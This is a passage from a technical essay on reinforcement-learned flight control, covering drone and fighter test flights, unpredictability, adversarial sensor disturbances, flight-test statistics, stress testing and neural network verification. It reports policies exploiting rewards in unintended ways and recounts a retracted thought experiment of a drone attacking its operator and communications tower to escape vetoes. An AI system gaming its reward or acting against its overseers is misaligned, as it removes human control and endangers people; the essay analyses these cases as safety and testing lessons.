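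The camera's flexible mount also shifted after impacts and repairs. A 2° error in the camera angle would misplace a gate 10 metres away by 35 centimetres. After a crash or repair, the team flew a lap with one of the safer networks, then used software to adjust the assumed camera angles until the predicted positions of the gates matched the recorded images. In simulated tests, this brought the average error below 1° on every axis. This calibration corrected the software around the policy, so the policy itself didn't need retraining.

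### A fixed-wing drone's rudder

There is less evidence from fixed-wing aircraft. The Delft drone's policy sets the throttle and control surfaces directly, 50 times a second, with no inner loop. It flew the real aircraft successfully, but its development showed that small mismatches between the simulator and the aircraft can matter.

In early flight tests, the software supplied data to the policy 10 to 20 times a second, although the policy had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. Slower updates could make the aircraft overshoot. For example, suppose a simple policy rolls the aircraft at 15° per second for every degree of bank error. With an error of 10°, it commands 150° per second. At 50 updates a second, the aircraft rolls 3° before the next reading, and the policy then slows the roll because the error is smaller. At 10 updates a second, the aircraft rolls 15° before the next reading,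 overshoots by 5° and has to roll back. One of the team's main lessons was to match the update rate used in training.

Another problem came from including the time since the start of the run in the policy's observation. In training, this time never exceeded a set limit. In the air, the software ran continuously while an operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the time soon passed any value used in training and the policy's behaviour became unpredictable. The team removed this input, which the policy didn't need.

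After the flights, the team discovered a simulator bug that mixed up two frames of reference. This added a force opposing every turn and made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy had flown the real aircraft anyway. Van Hamersveld and colleagues reasonably see this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a successful flight doesn't show that the simulator was right. The team trained more than 120 policies and describes only the one that succeeded in flight, so we can't tell from the study how often such a transfer works.

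That policy also kept swinging the rudder back and forth, and the aircraft visibly yawed from side to side even with its wings level. The same thing happened in the simulator, so the gap between simulation and reality can't be the cause. Earlier policies had swung the elevator back and forth, all the way to its limits.

The team tested several explanations for the oscillation. Airspeed was similar with and without it, so the policy probably wasn't using the sideways motion as an airbrake. The simulator bug was also an unlikely cause. The swings changed in size when the team fed in false values for an estimated distance in the observation. A conventional rudder controller did about as well in the policy's place, so the swings seem to have had little practical benefit. The team suspected that the swings earned some part of the reward but couldn't confirm it.

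### What smoother control costs

Oscillating commands wear out actuators, heat motors and waste energy. The usual remedy is a smoothness penalty, often based on the squared change in each command:

$$p_t = \lambda \sum_j \left(u_{t,j} - u_{t-1,j}\right)^2$$

Here $u_{t,j}$ is the command for control $j$ at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Marquis and Farhood use a penalty of this kind and another for commands near a control's limit, which encourages the policy to keep some movement in reserve.

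The Delft policy was also trained with a smoothness penalty, but it still oscillated. The penalty may have been too small to prevent this. Suppose the rudder swings to half its full deflection each way, five times a second. The team's formula divides the sum of the squared changes in command by 16, so the penalty averages about 0.003 per step before weighting. At one swing a second, it is about 24 times smaller, because the command changes so little from one step to the next. The reward for progress towards the goal can reach 1 per step on the same scale. Unless the penalty has a very large weight, moving the rudder like this barely reduces the policy's total reward. This could explain why training didn't remove the oscillation, but it doesn't explain why the oscillation began.

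A heavier penalty would suppress slower swings, but it would also delay useful corrections. If a gust requires an aileron change of 0.6, making the change in one step incurs a penalty of $0.36\lambda$, while spreading it evenly over three steps incurs $0.12\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours the slower correction, which finishes 40 milliseconds later at 50 commands a second. This delay hardly matters in calm air but could matter near a gate.

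One compromise is to penalize only large changes in motor commands. For MonoRace's two fastest networks, the penalty begins only when a command changes by more than 0.5 (M16) or 0.3 (M17) on a scale from 0 to 1. The four slower networks had no penalty on changes of any size, yet one of them, M23, flew fairly reliably.

### The X-62A, 2022 to 2026

The record on full-size aircraft is harder to judge because most results come from the organisations that ran the tests, and they have published hardly any success rates.

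AI agents first flew the X-62A, the modified F-16 from the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, in tests from 1 to 16 December 2022. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights, and FlightGlobal reports more than 17 hours of flying by the agents, which came from AFRL and four organisations working for DARPA. The flights showed that an agent could control a real fighter, but all the opponents were simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, for which it gives no figures.

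In 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes a gradual build-up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in just over a second. The safety pilots had a switch to disconnect the agent but never had to use it during the dogfights.

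This is good evidence that the programme could run such fights safely, but it shows little about how well the agents fought, because officials have withheld the results. Even a full list of wins and losses wouldn't give the success rate of any one version, because the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight showed that officials were confident in the safety arrangements, but it added little technical evidence.

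The next project, Have Remy, tested more directly whether training in simulation carries over to a real fighter. In 2025, students at the Air Force's test pilot school worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that fly a real aircraft to evade a simulated missile. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified, randomised simulations. The best moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew the X-62A over about half a dozen flights that autumn. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, or individual trials within the flights.

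The agents mostly flew as the crew expected, with some unfamiliar manoeuvres, including a turn under negative g. The participants who spoke to Aerospace America said the aim was to check the transfer from simulation to flight, and they all thought the transfer had worked. Some scenarios made escape from the missile impossible, so success wasn't measured by how often the agents evaded it. Lockheed Martin also tested software that measures how closely an agent's real flying matches its simulated flying. Those measurements would be the best evidence on transfer, but in its account the company says only that the transfer was robust.

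Lockheed Martin also reports that its engineers could reproduce in simulation what an agent had done in flight, then fix the agent and test the update within hours. Reproducing flights this way is a useful check on the simulator, since there is little reason to trust its predictions about new flights if it can't reproduce past ones.

In Have Remy, the agents still reacted to simulated threats. Have Heat, which ended in April 2026, gave them live data from an infrared sensor. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that test teams usually simulate sensor inputs because real ones are noisy, ambiguous and incomplete. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, the AI also locked onto its target itself, a task human operators had done in the earlier dogfights.

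Lockheed Martin says the X-62A completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights. The company doesn't say how many the aircraft attempted, so the figure doesn't give a success rate. The intercepts do show that the agent could work repeatedly with real sensor data, which went beyond the earlier tests. The Air Force is now fitting the X-62A with a new radar and plans to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027.

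### Learned control on standard fighters

Unlike the X-62A, a one-off research aircraft, the Gripen E is a production fighter, built by the Swedish company Saab. It flew with Centaur, an AI agent developed by the German company Helsing, in three test flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Osborne reports in *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen* that Centaur learned by reinforcement learning.

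On the third flight, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D in mock combat beyond visual range, with the aircraft too far apart for the pilots to see each other. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire simulated missiles. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the teams varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off data from the command-and-control network to test the agent's response. A Helsing executive said that Centaur had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying experience in a few hours of simulation.

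Saab's chief innovation officer said after the flights that a pilot could no longer be sure of beating an AI-supported opponent. The companies published no scores as evidence. The flights did show that an agent could move quickly from simulation to a production fighter, since the pre-flight testing had begun only six months earlier.

In the United States, the VENOM programme is converting ordinary F-16s into test aircraft for AI agents. On 16 July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had controlled one in flight. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. Smith (2026) adds in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that the modified jets began airworthiness flights in June, a month before the agent took control. The main achievement so far is the conversion, which should let engineers test agents on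 several aircraft instead of one. DARPA's announcement includes no success rates and doesn't describe how the agent learned to fly.

In November 2026, Saab announced that agents it had developed in-house had also flown the Gripen E in mock combat beyond visual range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes how the agents train over millions of simulated flight hours while software scores their actions against defined objectives. This sounds like reinforcement learning, but Saab says only that the agents use "various AI techniques". Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* also gives Saab's account, without success figures.

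### Uncrewed combat aircraft

All the fighters above carried a pilot who could take over. The US Air Force is also developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that take orders from a crewed fighter. However, the clearest evidence of learned control on an uncrewed combat aircraft comes from another type, the XQ-58. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* describes one-against-one intercepts with agents that ranged from scripted rules to deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a neural network). The test team later flew two XQ-58s alongside an F-15E and an F-16 against two opponents. That exercise was mainly about the pilots' workload, so we can't judge from it whether the learned agents did better than the scripted ones.

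News reports describe more flights of the newer jets than published tests of learning do. In February 2026, software called Sidekick controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, an operator on the ground sent commands and the software carried them out, while separate flight software handled automatic takeoffs and landings. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes a flight in October in which an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical orders and its software worked out the manoeuvres. A scripted system could do either of these things, so these flights don't show that the software used a learned policy.

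In the most recent flight, several Collaborative Combat Aircraft flew in formation and carried out air combat tactics beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) credits Hivemind, software from Shield AI. Shield AI has experience with learned control, having supplied one of the agents for the X-62A's first flights, but here too the formation and tactics don't show whether a learned policy was choosing the control inputs.

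## Why the behaviour is hard to predict

A learned policy can be deterministic and still surprise the people around the aircraft. Once the network's weights are fixed, the same observation on a given processor always produces the same command. But those people don't know the exact observation, and they couldn't work through the ten thousand multiplications that follow if they did. They have to predict the aircraft's behaviour from what they can see.

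*Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)* (Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes ideal determinism from functional determinism. A system has ideal determinism if exactly the same inputs always lead to exactly the same outputs. It has functional determinism if inputs that look the same to an observer lead to the same outputs. In the paper's example, a drone turns right when the angle to an obstacle is zero or more, and left when the angle is negative. If it meets one obstacle at +0.01° and another at −0.01°, it turns in opposite directions, although the two encounters look the same to an observer who can judge angles only to within a degree.

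The rule in that example is one line of script, so neural networks aren't the only source of this problem. Neidhoefer and colleagues also simulated several aircraft crossing paths using a hand-written collision-avoidance method. They ran it four times with tiny changes to the starting positions, and the aircraft took drastically different paths around each other. With another method that had them pass on the right, the aircraft behaved almost identically each time.

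PHANG-MAN's selector has thresholds wherever its two highest scores are equal. These thresholds are not written down, unlike those in a script, which an engineer can find and change.

Other pilots need to predict what an aircraft will do to avoid it. US rules require two pilots who meet head-on to turn right, so each knows what the other should do. If one aircraft turned left or right at random, the other pilot's best guess would be wrong half the time. In combat, however, being easy to predict is a weakness, so a dogfighting agent should be predictable to its own safety pilots but not to its opponent.

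### A left turn that began with a bank to the right

The missile-evasion project Have Remy shows how hard it is to predict what an aircraft will do without a stated plan. To turn left, a pilot normally banks left and pulls the stick back. One agent instead banked right and pushed the stick forward. Banking right turned the jet's belly to the left, and pushing the stick made the wings lift towards the belly, so the jet turned left. It did so under negative g, which lifts people out of their seats. The flight test engineer James Wang told Aerospace America that the crew floated through a "big outside turn" that ended in a dive.

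An aircraft can turn left by rolling left and pulling or by rolling right and pushing. Pilots usually prefer to pull because people tolerate negative g badly and fighters are built to withstand less of it. A policy learns this preference only if the reward or the simulator's limits favour pulling. If the policy rolls right and pushes, an observer who sees only the roll would expect a right turn.

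The crew had no planned route to compare with the jet's movements, but in the last round of simulation the test pilot students had rehearsed by sitting in a cockpit and watching the agents fly the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air. Most of the behaviour in flight was familiar, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents sometimes did things pilots wouldn't necessarily recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile. He didn't say how often this happened.

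An unfamiliar manoeuvre may be a good tactic, like the head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials, or it may be a fault. In Have Remy, the crew took over if the agent exceeded preset safety limits, which they could check without knowing whether the manoeuvre was a tactic or a fault.

### A difference of one part in a million

The differences between graphics processors that changed the winner of some of PHANG-MAN's simulated fights were only about one part in a million. A difference that small can matter if it keeps growing. If it doubles every $T$ seconds, then after $t$ seconds it has grown from $e_0$ to

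$$e(t) = e_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

Suppose two simulated aircraft start a thousandth of a millimetre apart, and the gap doubles every half second. (The doubling time is invented.)

| Time | Growth | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1 | 0.001 mm |
| 2.5 seconds | 32 | 0.03 mm |
| 5 seconds | 1,024 | 1 mm |
| 7.5 seconds | 32,768 | 3.3 cm |
| 10 seconds | 1,048,576 | 1 m |

Ten seconds is a small part of a five-minute fight. More precise measurements wouldn't help much, because making the initial gap a thousand times smaller would delay its growth to one metre by only about five seconds.

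Truncating the commands to two decimal places, as Pope and colleagues did, usually removes a tiny difference between them. Commands of 0.734218 and 0.734219 both become 0.73. But 0.7399996 and 0.7400002 become 0.73 and 0.74, which makes the difference much larger. If two commands differ by a millionth, the chance that they fall on opposite sides of such a boundary is about one in 10,000. PHANG-MAN sets four controls 50 times a second, so this would happen about once every 50 seconds, or less often if the controls spend much of their time at their limits. Truncation should therefore delay divergence between two fights, but it can't guarantee to prevent it.

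A real aircraft can avoid this problem by always using the same type of processor. But its sensors have errors far larger than one part in a million, and no two flights begin in exactly the same state. If a rounding difference can change the winner, ordinary variation between flights can too.

Small differences don't always grow. The three-line script from the first section steers the drone back to its line, so two drones that start a metre apart would be less than 40 centimetres apart after 14 seconds. Learned policies can be just as repeatable. Verraest and colleagues report that over five real flights of five laps on one of SkyDreamer's small tracks, laps two to five averaged 3.62 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.06. A dogfight is harder to repeat because the opponent reacts to every difference, and a few feet can decide whether a shot counts or an aircraft breaks the altitude limit.

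### Situations missing from training

A policy may also meet a situation unlike any in its training. To measure the effect, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, trained four policies to fly a small drone past obstacles to a goal, using a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view. The policies had the same reward but were trained on different arrangements of five tall panels. The team then tested each policy in 200 simulated flights per type of layout, including a new type with ten randomly placed panels.

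| Layouts in training | Crashes in the same type of layout | Crashes with ten panels |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 0.5% | 44.5% |
| Five fixed layouts | 11.5% | 44.5% |
| Varied, with panels spread evenly | 7.5% | 27.0% |
| Varied, with panels placed at random | 11.5% | 32.5% |

The policy trained on one layout crashed the least in that layout, with one crash in 200 flights, but tied for the most crashes in the new layout, with 89. Its performance in the familiar layout therefore didn't predict its performance in the new one. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole increase, because ten panels are harder for any policy to avoid than five. But the policy trained on evenly spread panels crashed much less often in the same test, which suggests that narrow training caused a large part of the increase.

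The team then tried all four policies on a real drone. In a corridor with five panels, much like the simulation, each policy succeeded in all three trials. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects as obstacles, the policy trained on one layout failed all three trials, while the other three succeeded every time. These results agree with the simulation, though three trials is a small sample.

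The success rate of a learned controller for stunts in a road vehicle fell even further, from a reported 90.11% to 16.9% when *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tested it with other starting states, weather and settings. A stricter definition of success accounts for only 1.8 percentage points of the drop. Most of the rest comes from the new conditions, because the developers had refined the controller around a single operating point.

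Policies sometimes work well in conditions they were not trained on. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a policy designed to fly many different quadrotors. In training, all four motors and propellers on any one drone produced thrust in the same way. The policy still flew a real drone with four different propellers, some with two blades and some with three. It also recovered after someone hit the drone hard enough to tilt it by more than 90°.

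Policies sometimes succeed outside the conditions they were trained on, which makes it harder to predict where they will fail. SkyDreamer completed a flight with a failing battery even though the maximum motor speed fell below the range used in training. On a larger track, it completed five of six flights. The drone that crashed had camera angles outside the training range, which Verraest and colleagues consider the likely cause. The policy tolerated the lower motor speed but probably not the camera angles, and an engineer could not have predicted this difference from the training ranges.

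### Inputs disturbed on purpose

An attacker can look for the inputs that a policy handles worst. Suppose a neuron has 24 inputs, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, and each input is wrong by 0.01. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the neuron's sum typically changes by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the signs so that every error pushes the sum the same way:

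$$\Delta = 0.01 \times \left(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_{24}|\right) = 0.12$$

That is about five times the typical random change. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 78 for a 64 by 96 depth image like the one Zanatta's drone used. A policy can therefore pass many tests with random sensor noise and still be vulnerable to a much smaller, deliberately designed disturbance.

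*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) tested such disturbances on policies that keep small drones apart in simulated traffic. An ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions until the disturbance rate reached about 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Above that rate, near-collisions rose steeply, to about 18 per simulated run at 0.95. A policy trained to resist the disturbances had almost none up to 0.35 and about five at 0.95. The disturbances at each step were independent of earlier ones, but real attacks on satellite navigation usually persist, so the results may not carry over to them.

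A persistent attack can be hard to notice. If a false GPS signal slowly shifts the measured position to the right, the policy steers left to correct an error that doesn't exist. The measured position stays close to the planned path while the drone itself drifts away from it. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods which block unsafe commands can miss this, because each command looks safe according to the false data.

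To remedy this, they train the policy on a summary of the drone's state that accounts for the attack. In simulation, one network produces this summary using information about which sensor is under attack and how severely. A second network learns to produce nearly the same summary from recent sensor readings alone, and the drone uses this second network in flight.

### Training the same policy again

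Engineers who repeat a training run with the same reward, simulator and settings usually get a different policy. The initial weights, the commands tried during training and the conditions of each simulated flight are random, so two runs can produce policies that fly the aircraft differently.

Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*. They trained policies to keep a small simulated aircraft on a curved path in strong wind. In some runs, the simulator's aerodynamics varied at random. In others, a second network, the adversary, learned to change the aerodynamics in the ways that most degraded the policy's performance. For each method and length of training, the team trained four policies and flew each one 1,000 times. The table shows each policy's greatest distance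 from the path during a flight, averaged over its flights.

| Training | The four policies, best to worst | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation, 100 rounds | 6.92, 8.05, 9.05, 9.99 m | 3.07 m |
| Random variation, 500 rounds | 7.25, 8.17, 9.18, 10.65 m | 3.40 m |
| Adversary, 100 rounds | 9.49, 10.18, 10.74, 13.00 m | 3.51 m |
| Adversary, 500 rounds | 5.78, 6.62, 6.66, 6.76 m | 0.98 m |

After 500 rounds of random variation, the worst policy strayed 47% farther on average than the best. Each average covers 1,000 flights, so luck in the test flights is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Longer training didn't make these policies more alike. The adversary did, but only after 500 rounds. Four policies are too few to measure the range precisely.

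In Zanatta's ten-panel test, the policy trained on evenly spread panels crashed less often than the one trained on fully random panels, 27% against 32.5%. The table reports only one policy of each kind, and because results vary between training runs, another pair might reverse the order. The much larger gap between narrow and varied training is less likely to disappear.

Policies can also differ in ways their scores don't show. Verraest and colleagues found that some SkyDreamer training runs gave accurate internal estimates of the drone's physical properties, while others gave poor ones that drifted over time, even though the drone flew about equally well. When engineers retrain a policy to fix one fault, they can't assume the rest of its behaviour will stay the same.

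### Rewards met in ways nobody intended

A policy can earn its reward in an unwanted way, as with the on-off motor commands that SkyDreamer's team had to discourage. The reward covered progress, passing through gates and avoiding very fast rotation. Verraest and colleagues note that such commands can be the best solution in simulation, although they overheat real motors. The simulator modelled each motor's speed but not its temperature, so the simulated drone could fly this way without penalty.

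The team addressed this by adding a small penalty on changes in the average command only, because penalizing every random change would have worked against the training bonus for randomness.

At a London conference in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a scenario that he later called a thought experiment. A drone that earned points for destroying missile sites attacked its operator for vetoing strikes. After training penalised that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Many news reports treated this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation.

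A badly written reward could favour the behaviour in the story, where a drone attacks its operator to stop the vetoes. If the drone loses 10 points for a veto and none for attacking the operator, the attack gives the higher total. But training could find this solution only in a simulator where the drone can attack its operator and the vetoes then stop. As a thought experiment, the story is a reason to check what a reward leaves out, but it isn't evidence of what any trained drone has done.

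### Forecasting the result without the path

Average results are much easier to forecast than single manoeuvres. MonoRace's average lap times in simulation closely matched those in real flight, although its crash rates matched less closely.

Nobody can forecast a human pilot's exact stick movements either, and two good pilots may fly the same approach differently. Neidhoefer and colleagues argue that shared rules make pilots predictable enough to fly near each other, though they give no measurements of how consistently pilots behave. By that standard, people need to know which way an autonomous aircraft will turn when it meets them, rather than its every command in advance, and engineers can write and test a rule for that.

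In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) had a simulated aircraft forecast how well it would do on a mission to visit as many of six targets as it could in 60 seconds. Before the mission, the software ran 25 simulations of it and counted the outcomes. A planner chose the commands using a neural network that had learned how the aircraft moves, so this was not a frozen policy of the kind described so far. But the forecasting method only requires a system that engineers can simulate.

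In calm air, the aircraft almost always visited three targets, sometimes the three on the left and sometimes those on the right. The forecast of three targets was therefore very reliable, but it didn't show which way the aircraft would turn. In a steady wind of about 7 metres per second, the average fell to 2.5 targets, and individual runs ranged from none to four.

The software turns these outcomes into a score between −1 and 1. If $z^*$ is the lowest result the operator will accept and $P(z)$ is the share of simulated missions that achieve result $z$, the score is

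$$\frac{U - L}{U + L}, \qquad U = \sum_{z \ge z^*} (z - z^* + 1)\,P(z), \qquad L = \sum_{z < z^*} (z^* - z)\,P(z)$$

$U$ grows with the chance of success and with how far the results exceed the minimum. $L$ grows with the chance of failure and with how far the results fall short. Suppose that in wind, 10% of missions reach four targets, 50% reach three, 25% two, 10% one and 5% none. These shares are invented, but they match the reported average and spread. If the operator wants at least three targets, $U$ is 0.7 and $L$ is 0.6, so the score is about 0.08. The software would report "fair", meaning roughly an even chance. For at least four targets, the score is about −0.88, or "very bad". The score isn't a probability. Although 60% of these missions reach at least three targets, the score for that goal is close to zero because some of the failures miss by a lot.

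Earlier studies with ground vehicles, which Conlon and colleagues cite, found that reports like these helped people decide which tasks to give a vehicle. The aircraft version has not yet been tested with operators or in real flight. The accuracy of its forecast also depends on the accuracy of its simulator, and the forecast took about 47 seconds to produce for a 60-second mission. If the wind changes during a flight, a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving while the software makes a new forecast, whereas a ground robot could stop and wait.

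### Reading the network's own estimates

Another approach is to look inside the network. Verraest and colleagues could read the simulated drone's speed from SkyDreamer's hidden state to within about half a metre per second. They could also read the thrust from its propellers, but not the drone's drag. An engineer can't tell from these estimates what the drone will do next.

Zanatta and colleagues' system comes closer to doing that. It includes a world model, a network that predicts what the drone's sensors will measure after each command. The team tested these predictions by repeatedly cutting off the real sensor data as the drone flew through a corridor with obstacles. The drone alternated between 2.5 seconds with sensor data and 5 seconds in which the policy received only predictions, and it flew 24.7 metres without a collision.

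The team used the predictions to fly the drone, but the predictions could also show a supervisor its likely path over the next few seconds. This forecast would be less accurate further ahead, since the error in the predicted depth images was 60% higher after 5 seconds than in the first half second. It would also be least reliable where a supervisor most needed it. In simulation, the world model trained on a single layout lost the most accuracy in the new ten-panel layout, where its policy crashed in 44.5% of flights.

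## What testing and mathematical proof can establish

Engineers can test a learned policy, or they can try to prove mathematically that it meets a requirement. A flight test includes everything that acts on the real aircraft, but engineers can make only a limited number of flights. A proof can cover every state in a range at once, but it applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft and to the requirement as written.

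### Hours without a failure

Suppose an aircraft fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. Its chance of flying $n$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which equals 5% when

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an aircraft flies $n$ hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$ per hour, because an aircraft with a higher rate would get through those $n$ hours less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

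| Failure rate to establish | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Testing can realistically establish the first of these rates, since ten drones could each fly 300 hours. The last is roughly what regulators expect of equipment whose failure could destroy an airliner.

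In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing can't establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, learned or not. They consider a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Engineers would wait an average of over a million years to see one failure if they tested a single copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

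Extrapolating from the faults already fixed doesn't help much. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. With a learned policy, hours flown before a fix are also weaker evidence about the retrained network, because retraining may have changed how it behaves in other situations.

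The flights described in earlier sections establish little about rare failures. Agents flew the X-62A for more than 17 hours in December 2022 without a major problem. Even if a single policy had flown the whole time, 17 hours couldn't rule out an average of one serious failure every six hours. Similarly, Song's more powerful drone completed all 15 of its test laps, but a drone that crashed on 18% of its laps would still complete 15 in a row about one time in twenty.

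All these figures assume that the tests resemble later use. A thousand hours in calm air are poor evidence about flight in a storm.

### What simulated hours add

A billion simulated one-minute missions add up to about 17 million hours. If a frozen policy flew them all without a failure, its failure rate in the simulator would be below one in 5.6 million hours. That limit is far lower than any flight test could establish. Establishing a limit of one in a billion hours would take 180 times as many missions.

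This result carries over to the aircraft only if the simulator includes whatever makes the real aircraft fail, and makes it happen about as often. The total failure rate has two parts:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{simulated}} + \lambda_{\text{missing}}$$

More simulation can give a very low upper bound on the probability of failure from causes the simulator includes. It provides no evidence about failures from other causes, so engineers still need real flights, and the rule of three still applies to those flights. For example, a million more simulated flights of MonoRace's M17 network wouldn't have revealed the accelerometer fault behind its real crashes, because the simulator left out errors in the position estimate.

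Someone also has to decide whether each simulated flight was a failure. That is easy for a crash, but much harder for a strange manoeuvre that ends well.

### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation spends most of its time on uneventful flights. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent that tries to make the system fail. This agent controls the surroundings, such as the gusts, the sensor errors or another aircraft's manoeuvres. Almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough, so the agent looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that causes a failure:

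$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{such that the system fails}$$

Suppose gusts are independent and follow a bell curve, and a drone crashes after either one gust of four standard deviations or three consecutive gusts of two standard deviations each. A gust of $x$ standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood of the gust sequence by $x^2/2$, so the single large gust lowers it by 8 and the three smaller ones lower it by 6 in total. The sequence with three smaller gusts is therefore about seven times as likely ($e^2 \approx 7.4$), and engineers should probably deal with it first.

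*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the FAA was developing to prevent mid-air collisions. The team simulated encounters between two or three aircraft and searched for the likeliest near-collisions. It also compared the prototypes with TCAS, the older system that ACAS X was to replace, and reported the results to the developers.

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied the method to the software that predicts an aircraft's path, looking for inconsistencies in its predicted turns and ground track. The search found more failures than the baseline methods did, and those failures were more likely to occur.

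The search needs only a simulator and a way to recognise failure, so it can work on a network of any size. Each failure it finds is a specific flight that engineers can replay. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the system is safe, because the agent may have missed a failure. The ranking of the failures also depends on $p$, the engineers' estimate of how common each disturbance is.

### Two neurons, four cases

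Ruling out a failure altogether takes a proof that covers every input in a range. Since there are infinitely many inputs, verification software has to work with the whole range at once. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the difficulty:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest method finds bounds for each neuron separately. The first neuron's output is between 0 and 2, and the second's is between 0 and 1. The first output minus the second must therefore lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

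The true range of $y$ is 0 to 1. An output of −1 would require $x$ to be 0 in the first neuron and 2 in the second, but both neurons receive the same $x$. If $y$ were a rudder command with a limit of 1.5, this method couldn't prove that the network stays within the limit, even though its output never exceeds 1.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer, because the network is linear within each case and its range is easy to calculate. For $x$ up to 1, the second neuron outputs zero and $y = x$, which ranges from 0 to 1. For $x$ above 1, both neurons are active and $y = x - (x - 1) = 1$.

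The first neuron is never off in this range, so only two of the four possible cases need checking. Each extra ReLU neuron can double the number of cases, so $n$ neurons can produce up to $2^n$. Ten neurons can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast for every problem of this kind, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Practical tools therefore try to avoid most of the splitting of neurons into two cases. Their tool, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that would break the required property. During the search, it lets some neurons temporarily violate the ReLU rule, then repairs them one by one. It splits a neuron only when repairs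 aren't enough, and can often ignore many neurons altogether.

### ACAS Xu: a table turned into 45 networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises turns to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculated the advice by dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible collisions to score every advisory in every situation on a grid. These scores play the same role as a critic's estimates of future reward, but the designers calculated them from a model instead of learning them from simulated flights.

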